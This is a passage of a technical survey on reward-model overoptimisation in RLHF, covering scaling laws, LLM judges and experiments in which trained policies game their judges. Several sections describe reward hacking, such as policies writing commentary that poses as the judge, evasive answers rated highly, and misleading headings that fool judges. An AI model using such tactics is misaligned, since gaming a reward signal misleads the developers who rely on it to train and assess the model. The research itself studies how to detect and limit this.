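Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with openly available models as groundwork for a study of ensembles. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the gold model, trained on human preferences, had 7 billion. Their best-of-$n$ results showed a similar trend with proxy size to Gao and colleagues' results. They were limited to 12,500 samples per prompt, about 8.4 nats, and within that range overoptimisation was hard to see until they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. Human labellers disagree at close to that rate, so clean synthetic labels may make reward models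 look safer than they would be in practice.

Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 6,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000 with the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, because the policy learned more slowly against it. Reward hacking can therefore appear to start later with a large reward model simply because the policy has not moved as far by a given step. Comparing runs at equal KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did, avoids this mistake.

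### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit a proxy's errors sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

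One explanation they offer is that RLHF mostly reweights answers that the starting policy could already give. A larger policy would then start with better answers but would not search among them any harder. They tested only two policy sizes, though, and caution that a closer study might find a trend. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) also found that larger policies gain less, this time at much larger sizes. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. The paper did not track a gold reward against KL divergence, so it leaves open whether the larger policies exploited the reward model more.

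Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty was in effect a form of early stopping. They varied the penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, with the same gold reward as an unpenalised run stopped there. The penalty did let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but with no measurable rise in gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards widened.

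Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why. In Coste and colleagues' noisy-label runs with a single reward model, a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation but considerably reduced final performance. Early stopping would also reduce final performance if it came well before the peak.

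### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for a proxy fixed at 12 million parameters, and found that more comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not follow the number of comparisons as neatly as the number of parameters, and the team proposed no law for the effect of data.

Gao and colleagues found a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on 2,000 comparisons left gold reward unchanged, whereas a single pass over 8,000 improved it substantially. Larger proxies generally improved faster past the threshold but, surprisingly, did not need much less data than small ones to reach it. This similarity in thresholds contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues suspected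 that it might be peculiar to their setup.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing law. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, meaning the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

The smaller quantity limits the gain. With little optimisation, the gain grows as $\sqrt{K}$, which is the linear growth in $d$ that earlier work had found. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains.

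The law comes from a simplified model of RLHF. Each response in a large set has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The base policy picks among the candidates independently of their rewards, so its average gold reward is $\mu$. The trained policy can use the $M$ comparisons in any way. Its gain $\Delta$ is its average gold reward minus $\mu$, and two separate arguments give upper bounds on $\Delta$.

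**The limit from the KL budget.** A standard inequality relates the average of any quantity $f$ under two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f}\big].$$

Let $P$ describe the trained policy's choices and $Q$ the base policy's, and let $f$ be $t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the chosen response's gold reward and $t$ is any positive number. The base policy chooses blindly, so its reward follows the normal distribution and the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

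$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. So a policy that stays close to a blind one can't perform much better than that one, however good its information is.

**The limit from the comparisons.** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of them are candidates for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, whose expected reward therefore remains $\mu$. So the policy can do no better than pick the best candidate among those that appear in the comparisons. The highest of $N$ independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average, which here gives

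$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

Both limits hold, so the lower one applies. The paper also shows that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses gives their full ranking, and picking the best candidates from it yields a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min(K,\log(p\sqrt{M}))}$ when the budget and the data are large. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, this is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit. The gain has the same form for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the guarantee then depends on how noisy the labels are.

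The practical rule is to let $K$ grow as $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For example, if $M=100{,}000$ and $p=0.01$, then $pM$ is 1,000 and the budget is about 6.9 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the budget to 9.2 nats but increase the upper bound on the gain by only 15%. For best-of-$n$, whose KL divergence is close to $\log n-1$ when $n$ is large, the rule amounts to increasing $n$ in proportion to the number of comparisons.

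In this model, a shortage of comparisons limits how high gold reward can go but does not explain why it later falls. The ideal proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and gives the average score to any response that the comparisons leave out. Optimising harder against this proxy never lowers expected gold reward, which levels off instead. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves must therefore come from a fault that the ideal proxy lacks, most plausibly that a neural network gives confident scores to text unlike anything in its training data. How far gold reward falls depends on how the reward model extrapolates to such text.

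### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. By adding prompts, they increased the number of pairs, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they found the $n$ at which each proxy's best-of-$n$ choices had the highest average gold reward, and fitted $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ to these peaks. They also tried reweighting the sampled responses according to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

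The share of variation that the formula explains ($R^2$) was high throughout:

| Proxy size | Labels | $R^2$, best-of-$n$ | $R^2$, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

In the noisy runs, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. The law also held even though the data departed from its assumptions. On four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely, the gold scores were not normally distributed.

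These numbers are stronger evidence for slow, logarithmic growth than for $\sqrt{\log M}$ specifically. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-$n$, growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fit badly, with $R^2$ values of 0.571 and 0.803. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ reached 0.990, and with noisy labels it fit marginally better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, so it is almost a straight line in $\log M$. With exact labels, however, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for both larger proxies.

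The smooth fit also casts some doubt on the 2,000-comparison threshold. Judging by their spacing, about three of the ten proxies behind each curve were trained on 2,000 comparisons or fewer, yet a formula with no threshold fits all ten well. Aouad and colleagues' smallest proxy was a much newer and larger model than most of Gao and colleagues', which may be why it needed less data to start learning.

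The experiment has two large gaps. A gold model supplied all the labels, so the law is untested on human preferences, with their shared mistakes. The experiment also trained no policy. Both optimisation methods choose among responses that the starting policy had already produced, whereas PPO can teach a policy to write responses that it would almost never have given. The rule for $K$ is particularly hard to apply to PPO, because the fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, and PPO uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. Coste and colleagues plotted PPO runs out to 150 nats. A KL budget of 7 or 9 nats, sensible for best-of-$n$, could end a PPO run long before its peak.

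### More parameters or more comparisons

Gao and colleagues' $\beta$ falls as the reward model gets larger, whereas Aouad and colleagues' formula has no term for size because they assume that a comparison gives information only about the responses being compared. Real reward models generalise from one response to another, and a larger pretrained model starts with more information about what makes an answer correct. Part of the benefit of a larger reward model is therefore information that would otherwise have to come from comparisons.

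Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, a developer would have to roughly triple the number of comparisons to match one doubling of the reward model. Which option is cheaper depends on whether a larger pretrained model already exists. If it does, using it mostly adds computing costs, whereas collecting more comparisons requires more human labelling.

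Later work shows that larger reward models continue to do better, but not on every test. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), which trains reward models to tell the outputs of different policies apart, reports that validation loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, with an $R^2$ of 0.989. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), four reward models from the Qwen3 family were trained on the same 26 million pairs. On a best-of-$n$ test of helpfulness and harmlessness, the average score rose steadily from 68.8 at 0.6 billion parameters to 76.2 at 8 billion. On a test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.5, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 72.9.

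The benefit of more preference data can also depend on the reward model's size. With more training pairs, the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model improved on all the tests that had objectively correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some of these tests but got worse on harder ones, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none. All three sizes benefited from more data on tests that pair good answers with subtly flawed ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses that policies exploit may stem partly from too little training data. More data did not help at any size on matters of taste, such as which chatbot reply users prefer. Part of the reason is that the people and language models judging replies often reward length and formatting, which the WorldPM models had learned to discount.

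Hou and colleagues found a similar division when they used PPO to train a 9-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data. With four responses per prompt, the average score on five benchmarks with known answers rose from 50.7 before training to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger. With 16 responses per prompt, the larger model's advantage shrank to 0.6 points. On AlignBench, a test of open-ended chat, the policy trained with the smaller reward model scored higher, and Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the preference labels.

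In a separate experiment on mathematics, Hou and colleagues enlarged a reward model's training set by adding either new questions or more solutions to the same questions. For a given number of examples, adding questions worked better. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged their datasets by adding prompts, so they measured slow growth even with the more effective method.

Validation loss may capture the effect of a tenfold change in parameters or comparisons, but it is a poor guide for choosing among reward models of the same size. Gao and colleagues proposed that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their combination of size and data, and found weak evidence for this. But when Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed, the one with the highest validation loss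 did not overoptimise under best-of-$n$, while others with lower losses did.

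## Language models as judges: size, reasoning and training length

The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments output a number directly. A judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text, so a developer can try to improve its scoring either by using a larger model or by having the judge write out its reasoning before it decides. Both changes usually make a judge more accurate on fixed test data. Larger judges also tend to train better policies, but reasoning judges often do not.

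### How a verdict becomes a reward

The simplest judge answers a yes-or-no question, as in Wang's experiments, where the reward was the judge's confidence that a solution was correct. The judge did not have to write anything. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit. Wang took the difference

$$G=\text{logit}(\text{Yes})-\text{logit}(\text{No})$$

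and turned it into a reward between 0 and 1, $\sigma(aG+b)$, choosing the constants $a$ and $b$ for each judge from solutions sampled before training. The reward is therefore graded. A solution that raises the judge's confidence from 60% to 70% earns more, even though the answer is "yes" both times.

Liu and colleagues had their judges score each response from 0 to 9 and averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it.

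Raychev and colleagues used pairwise judges, which read two stories written for the same prompt and output A or B. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the judge preferred a different story each time. They trained the policy on the remaining pairs with online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs sampled from the current policy, so the stories the judge compares change as the policy learns.

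A reasoning judge first writes a trace $z$ and then gives a verdict that depends on it:

$$P(\text{A})=\sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{A}\mid z).$$

Summing over every possible trace is infeasible, so in practice the judge samples one or a few, which makes the reward noisier and increases the compute it requires. Raychev and colleagues sampled one trace per ordering because a majority vote over 5 or 16 traces improved accuracy only modestly.

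### Accurate judges that trained weaker policies

Raychev and colleagues studied creative writing, where no automatic check exists. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the story with more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 22,000 more pairs, and trained an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge on these at each of five sizes: 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

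They used these judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters for about 460 steps. Every ten steps, they saved a set of stories for the gold evaluator to rate by Elo. A 100-point Elo lead means winning 64% of contests, and a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often at every size. Yet the answer-only judges trained policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings:

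| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
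| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, and five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals are too narrow because they reflect only the choice of contests. Each setting had a single training run per judge, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

The runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge show how the difference arose. In a separate set of contests, whose ratings are not comparable with those of the full sweep, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961 gold Elo. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating in contests decided by the reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. This is a large case of overoptimisation, since at those gold ratings the policy from step 320 would beat the final one about 85% of the time.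 However, ratings were noisy between snapshots, and the same policy was rated 577 ten steps before the end. Across all eight settings, policies lost an average of 130 points between peak and finish with reasoning judges, and 60 with answer-only judges.

### Reasoning or the way the judge was trained?

Raychev and colleagues changed the training objective along with the format. They trained the answer-only judges by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the gold verdict, and the reasoning judges with GRPO, which rewarded a correct verdict but gave no guidance on the reasoning. The weaker policies could therefore be due to the written reasoning, GRPO, or the combination.

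*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that written reasoning has a small effect by itself. The experiment used two judges with no further training and changed only the instructed format, which was a critique followed by a verdict, a verdict alone, or a verdict followed by a critique. The judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train two small policies on medical and scientific questions, which gave 16 comparisons.

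Writing the critique first beat giving the verdict alone in seven comparisons, lost in eight and tied in one. Giving the verdict first, then the critique, did best in 12 of the 16. A critique can't change a verdict the judge has already written, so any real benefit here must come from the instruction to justify the verdict. Many of the differences were no larger than the spread between repeated runs. This result makes the training objective a likelier explanation for Raychev and colleagues' finding, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Zhang and colleagues compared finished policies and did not look for a peak and decline.

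Liu and colleagues trained policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, and their results appear to be the opposite of Raychev and colleagues'. All the policies trained with answer-only judges ended up severely hacking the reward. The gold scores of policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the best-performing of these policies scored well by giving the evasive responses described earlier, which the judge and the gold evaluator both wrongly rated highly.

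These reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, as Raychev and colleagues did. Policies hacked those judges much as they hacked answer-only ones, and the policies' gold scores fell. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, leaving out the imitation stage lowered agreement with the gold evaluator only from 85.9 to 85.1 (where 100 is perfect agreement), so the hacking would have been hard to predict from the test score.

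The two studies therefore agree, where their methods overlap, that reasoning judges trained only on verdicts were easy to exploit. The effect of imitation is less clear. It may teach a judge to reason better, but it may also pass on the gold evaluator's blind spots, in which case exploits that work on the judge would raise the gold score too. Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate reasoning that averaged 43, 200 or 982 tokens. The judges with longer reasoning produced policies with higher gold scores, which either explanation could account for.

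Raychev and colleagues' gold evaluator may also have favoured the answer-only runs, because it was an answer-only Qwen3 model, like the judges that did well by its standard. In a follow-up, the team showed a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 80 pairs of stories from policies at their peak gold ratings. It preferred the story from the answer-only run in 42 pairs, including 17 of the 40 where the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of the 40 where they had 14 billion. The 95% interval for the overall share is 42% to 63%, which is compatible with no difference. A high gold rating also did not guarantee varied writing. At the peak of the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

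The experiment is good evidence that accuracy on fixed data did not predict how highly the gold evaluator would rate the resulting policy, but much weaker evidence that answer-only judges produce better stories.

### Judges that train for too long

Training a judge for longer can also make it more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge during its GRPO training and used each copy to train a policy. The judge's accuracy on the gold labels rose from 59.7% before training to 71.5% at step 200, 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300. Yet training with the step 250 judge produced a better policy than training with the more accurate step 300 judge.

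This was one comparison in one domain, with fewer policy prompts than the main experiment (40,000 instead of 90,000), so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. There is a similar hint in the main runs. A policy trained with the original 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had not been trained on story preferences, finished at 542 gold Elo, while the policy whose judge had been fully trained finished at 501, though the order was reversed ten steps earlier. The clear benefit of training the judge was a higher peak gold Elo (803 instead of 542).

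Raychev and colleagues suggest that this happened because GRPO rewarded only the verdict. It would then have reinforced any reasoning that reached the right verdict on human stories, including reasoning that would fail on the policy's stories. They did not test this explanation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer some support for it in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, where they measured how many of the human experts' reasons a judge also gave. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same response as the experts. The reasons given by o3, the larger model, matched three of the experts' four and included the fact that the other response broke the length limit. The reasons given by o3-mini were the emojis and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", and matched none of the experts' reasons.

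A policy can easily learn to write such a heading whether or not it is true. When the team trained judges only for correct verdicts, the share of matching reasons declined. Rewarding the reasons as well reversed the decline, raising the share from 25% to 37%, and policies trained with the resulting judge did better on a creative-writing benchmark. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *R-Align* that the match between a judge's reasons and reference reasons helps predict the outcome of RLHF, even after accounting for the judge's accuracy. A judge's reasoning can therefore get worse while its accuracy improves, which would make a late checkpoint a worse source of reward. Neither study trained policies against successive checkpoints of one judge, so the link to Raychev and colleagues' result remains a hypothesis.

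The error rate is also an incomplete measure of a judge under DPO, because two judges that make the same number of mistakes can push the policy in different directions. For a given pair, let $\Delta$ be the gap in log-probability between the better and the worse response, measured relative to the starting policy. Raychev and colleagues show that reversing the label changes the gradient of the loss by $\beta\nabla\Delta$. This change differs from pair to pair, so the effect of a judge's mistakes depends on which pairs it mislabels.

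### Larger judges and larger policies

Judge size had a more consistent effect than format. Raychev and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter policies with answer-only judges of three sizes. The policies peaked at 1,488 gold Elo with the 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with the 8-billion and 1,719 with the 14-billion, so the gains continued even when the judge was more than three times the size of the policy. The pattern was less regular with reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge (1,507) did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,451).

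A fit across the 16 runs summarises the sweep. It relates the average gold rating of each run's five best snapshots to the logarithms of policy size and judge size:

| | Gain per doubling of policy size | Gain per doubling of judge size |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only judges | 176 Elo | 136 Elo |
| Reasoning judges | 119 Elo | 116 Elo |

The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it has six adjustable constants for 16 data points, and the runs cover only a few combinations of sizes. So it describes this sweep but can't reliably predict the effect of another doubling.

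Other experiments also favour larger judges, up to a point. Liu and colleagues found that larger answer-only judges generally delayed reward hacking and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent hacking. *RANGER* (2026), which trains an agent to retrieve information from a graph, reports much better results with a 24-billion-parameter judge than with an 8-billion-parameter one, but only a slight further improvement with 128 billion. The smallest judge gave the most generous rewards and the largest gave the strictest, which would be expected if the policy exploited more errors in smaller judges.

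A judge's training can matter more than its size. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which used a classifier trained on 500 labelled responses, scored 0.643 on science questions. A policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts scored 0.594. However, GPT-4o supplied the labels for the small judge and also graded the final policies, which gave the small judge an advantage.

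In Raychev and colleagues' sweep, the effect of policy size on hacking depended on the judge's format. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies reached their highest gold rating near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With an answer-only judge of the same size, the largest policy was still close to its best at step 450. One possible explanation for the early peaks is that a policy hacks sooner when it is strong relative to its judge.

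### The gap account and the judge account

According to the gap account, the difference in capability between policy and judge determines how quickly hacking develops. A policy that becomes more capable than its judge can produce errors the judge cannot recognise. According to the judge account, the speed depends on the judge's own quality, meaning how many wrong answers it accepts and how easily a policy can find them.

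Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state the gap account in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a policy of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The reward was the share of the judge's eight sampled verdicts that favoured the solution. The judge's own accuracy on the problems was about 67%. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising.

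Written reasoning gave the judge only limited protection. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained commentary in which it posed as the judge or a critic. The judge's visible responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over the run and became more superficial. Adding a critic, trained alongside the policy to argue against each solution, kept the verdicts accurate for much longer and raised peak accuracy to 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers.

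Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, and the policy hacked it faster. Both accounts predict this, because weakening the judge widens the policy's advantage over it and also makes the judge worse in absolute terms. An experiment has to pair several policies with several judges to tell the accounts apart.

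Wang used grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The policies were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems before training. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang trained 12 pairings using GRPO without a KL penalty and ran each two to four times.

Judge quality here is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen correct solution a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The capability gap is the judge's lead over the policy,

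$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}-\log\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}},$$

where accuracy is the share of problems that the policy solves before training. The table gives the onset at a fooled fraction of 0.3, averaged over runs, and the plateau:

| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
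| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 |
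| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 |

Before running the deciding experiments, Wang specified two comparisons for which the accounts make different predictions. One compares the small policy paired with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge to the larger policy paired with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The judge's lead over its policy is greater in the first pairing (a gap of 2.40, against 1.49), so under the gap account hacking should start no sooner there. But it started 2.6 times sooner at the 0.3 threshold and 3.5 times sooner at 0.5. The first pairing's plateau was also twice as high, and its policy had moved less than half as far in KL divergence when hacking began.

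The other comparison is between the small policy with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge. The gaps are 1.76 and 0.99 respectively, and hacking again started sooner and went further where the judge had the greater lead. Both results contradict the gap account and fit the judge account, since hacking started later with the better judge each time.

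### What 12 pairings cannot separate

Across all 12 pairings, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so judges that were initially better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones tended to end up accepting fewer wrong solutions. The plateau's correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. Onset had correlations of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals included zero.

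AUC and the gap are nearly the same measure here, so these results don't show that AUC matters and the gap doesn't. The gap is AUC on a different scale minus a constant for each policy, and there are only two policies. The difference between their correlations was 0.38 for the plateau and 0.36 for onset, and both intervals reached zero. Those intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the pairings as independent although many share a judge or a policy.

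AUC also depends on the policy being judged. Wang measured it on each policy's own solutions, and all four judges that faced both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's solutions. Under either account, the larger policy should therefore have hacked a given judge sooner. At the 0.3 threshold, it did so against only one of the four, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and that difference was within the margin of error, so neither account explains the effect of policy size in these data.

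Judges of similar size also differed widely between families. With the small policy, the plateaus for judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters were 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Within each family the larger judge had the lower plateau, though the two Llama judges came from different releases, as did the two OLMo judges. A developer choosing a judge would therefore learn more from its AUC on the policy's solutions than from its parameter count. Ranking by AUC gave the correct order of plateaus for three judges that Wang had held back for a blind test, but a random ranking would do so one time in six.

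The policies learned little or no mathematics from the judges in this experiment. No pairing gained more than four percentage points of held-out accuracy on average, and accuracy collapsed against the weakest judges, to 2% in one case. Accuracy on the training samples rose early on. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, random samples from the larger policy were correct 23 points more often, but the accuracy of its single most likely answer rose by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured, rather than learning new mathematics.

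The control runs, which used true correctness as the reward, had the same early rise, so the rise alone is not a sign of hacking. After that rise, only the larger policy clearly gained held-out accuracy in the control runs (the 5.4 points reported earlier, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6). Its flat accuracy in the other runs was therefore clearly due to the judges, but the smaller policy's may not have been.

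Better judges may not prevent reward hacking. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained policies on the same kind of problem using the policies' own verdicts. The share of answers judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also passed judges from other families and judges of up to 14 billion parameters, and 55% of them passed even when judges from three families all had to approve. Having the judge first commit to its own answer, instead of assessing the one it was shown, did work. Wang found less transfer between judges. Wrong solutions that had passed the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge were hardly more likely than before to pass a Llama judge, whereas those that had passed the larger Qwen judges sometimes did.

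### Does size relative to the policy matter?

Neither Raychev and colleagues nor Wang found anything special about the point where judge and policy are the same size. In the creative-writing runs, judges kept improving the policy well beyond that point. In the mathematics runs, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge was about 15 times the size of its policy and still came to accept 89% of wrong solutions. A rule such as "use a judge at least as large as the policy" would have been a poor guide in either experiment.

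Raychev and colleagues' larger policies peaked sooner against a reasoning judge, as the gap account predicts, whereas Wang's larger policy usually took longer to hack its judge. The disagreement may come partly from what they measured. Gold Elo reflects how well a policy writes as well as how much it exploits the judge, so a larger policy may peak sooner because it learns faster. Wang's fooled fraction counts only errors that the judge accepted.

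The studies also differ in the relative sizes of policy and judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy that peaked earliest was twice the size of its judge, while almost all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy. The exception, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, solved 58.5% of the problems, close to the policy's 61%. Hacking began no sooner against it than against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. But the Qwen3 judge came from a different model family than the policy, and the plateau in the comparison run was already so high that a higher one would have been hard to detect. The gap account is most plausible when the policy is clearly more capable than its judge, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has yet tested several policies against each of several judges under that condition.

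## Reward model properties that accuracy does not show

Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons measures how often a reward model ranks the better response higher. But training also depends on how far apart the scores are, and on how the reward model scores responses unlike those in the comparisons. Two reward models with the same accuracy can differ in both ways and therefore lead to very different policies.

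### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained policies to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using the QA-FEEDBACK dataset of 3,853 training questions. They treated relevance, factuality and completeness as three tasks with separate reward models. The policies were small, from T5-small (60 million parameters) to T5-large (770 million). The reward models all had the same architecture, and the researchers varied their accuracy by training them for between 2 and 5,730 steps. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. Chen and colleagues then trained the policies with PPO and scored the results with a separate evaluator for each task.

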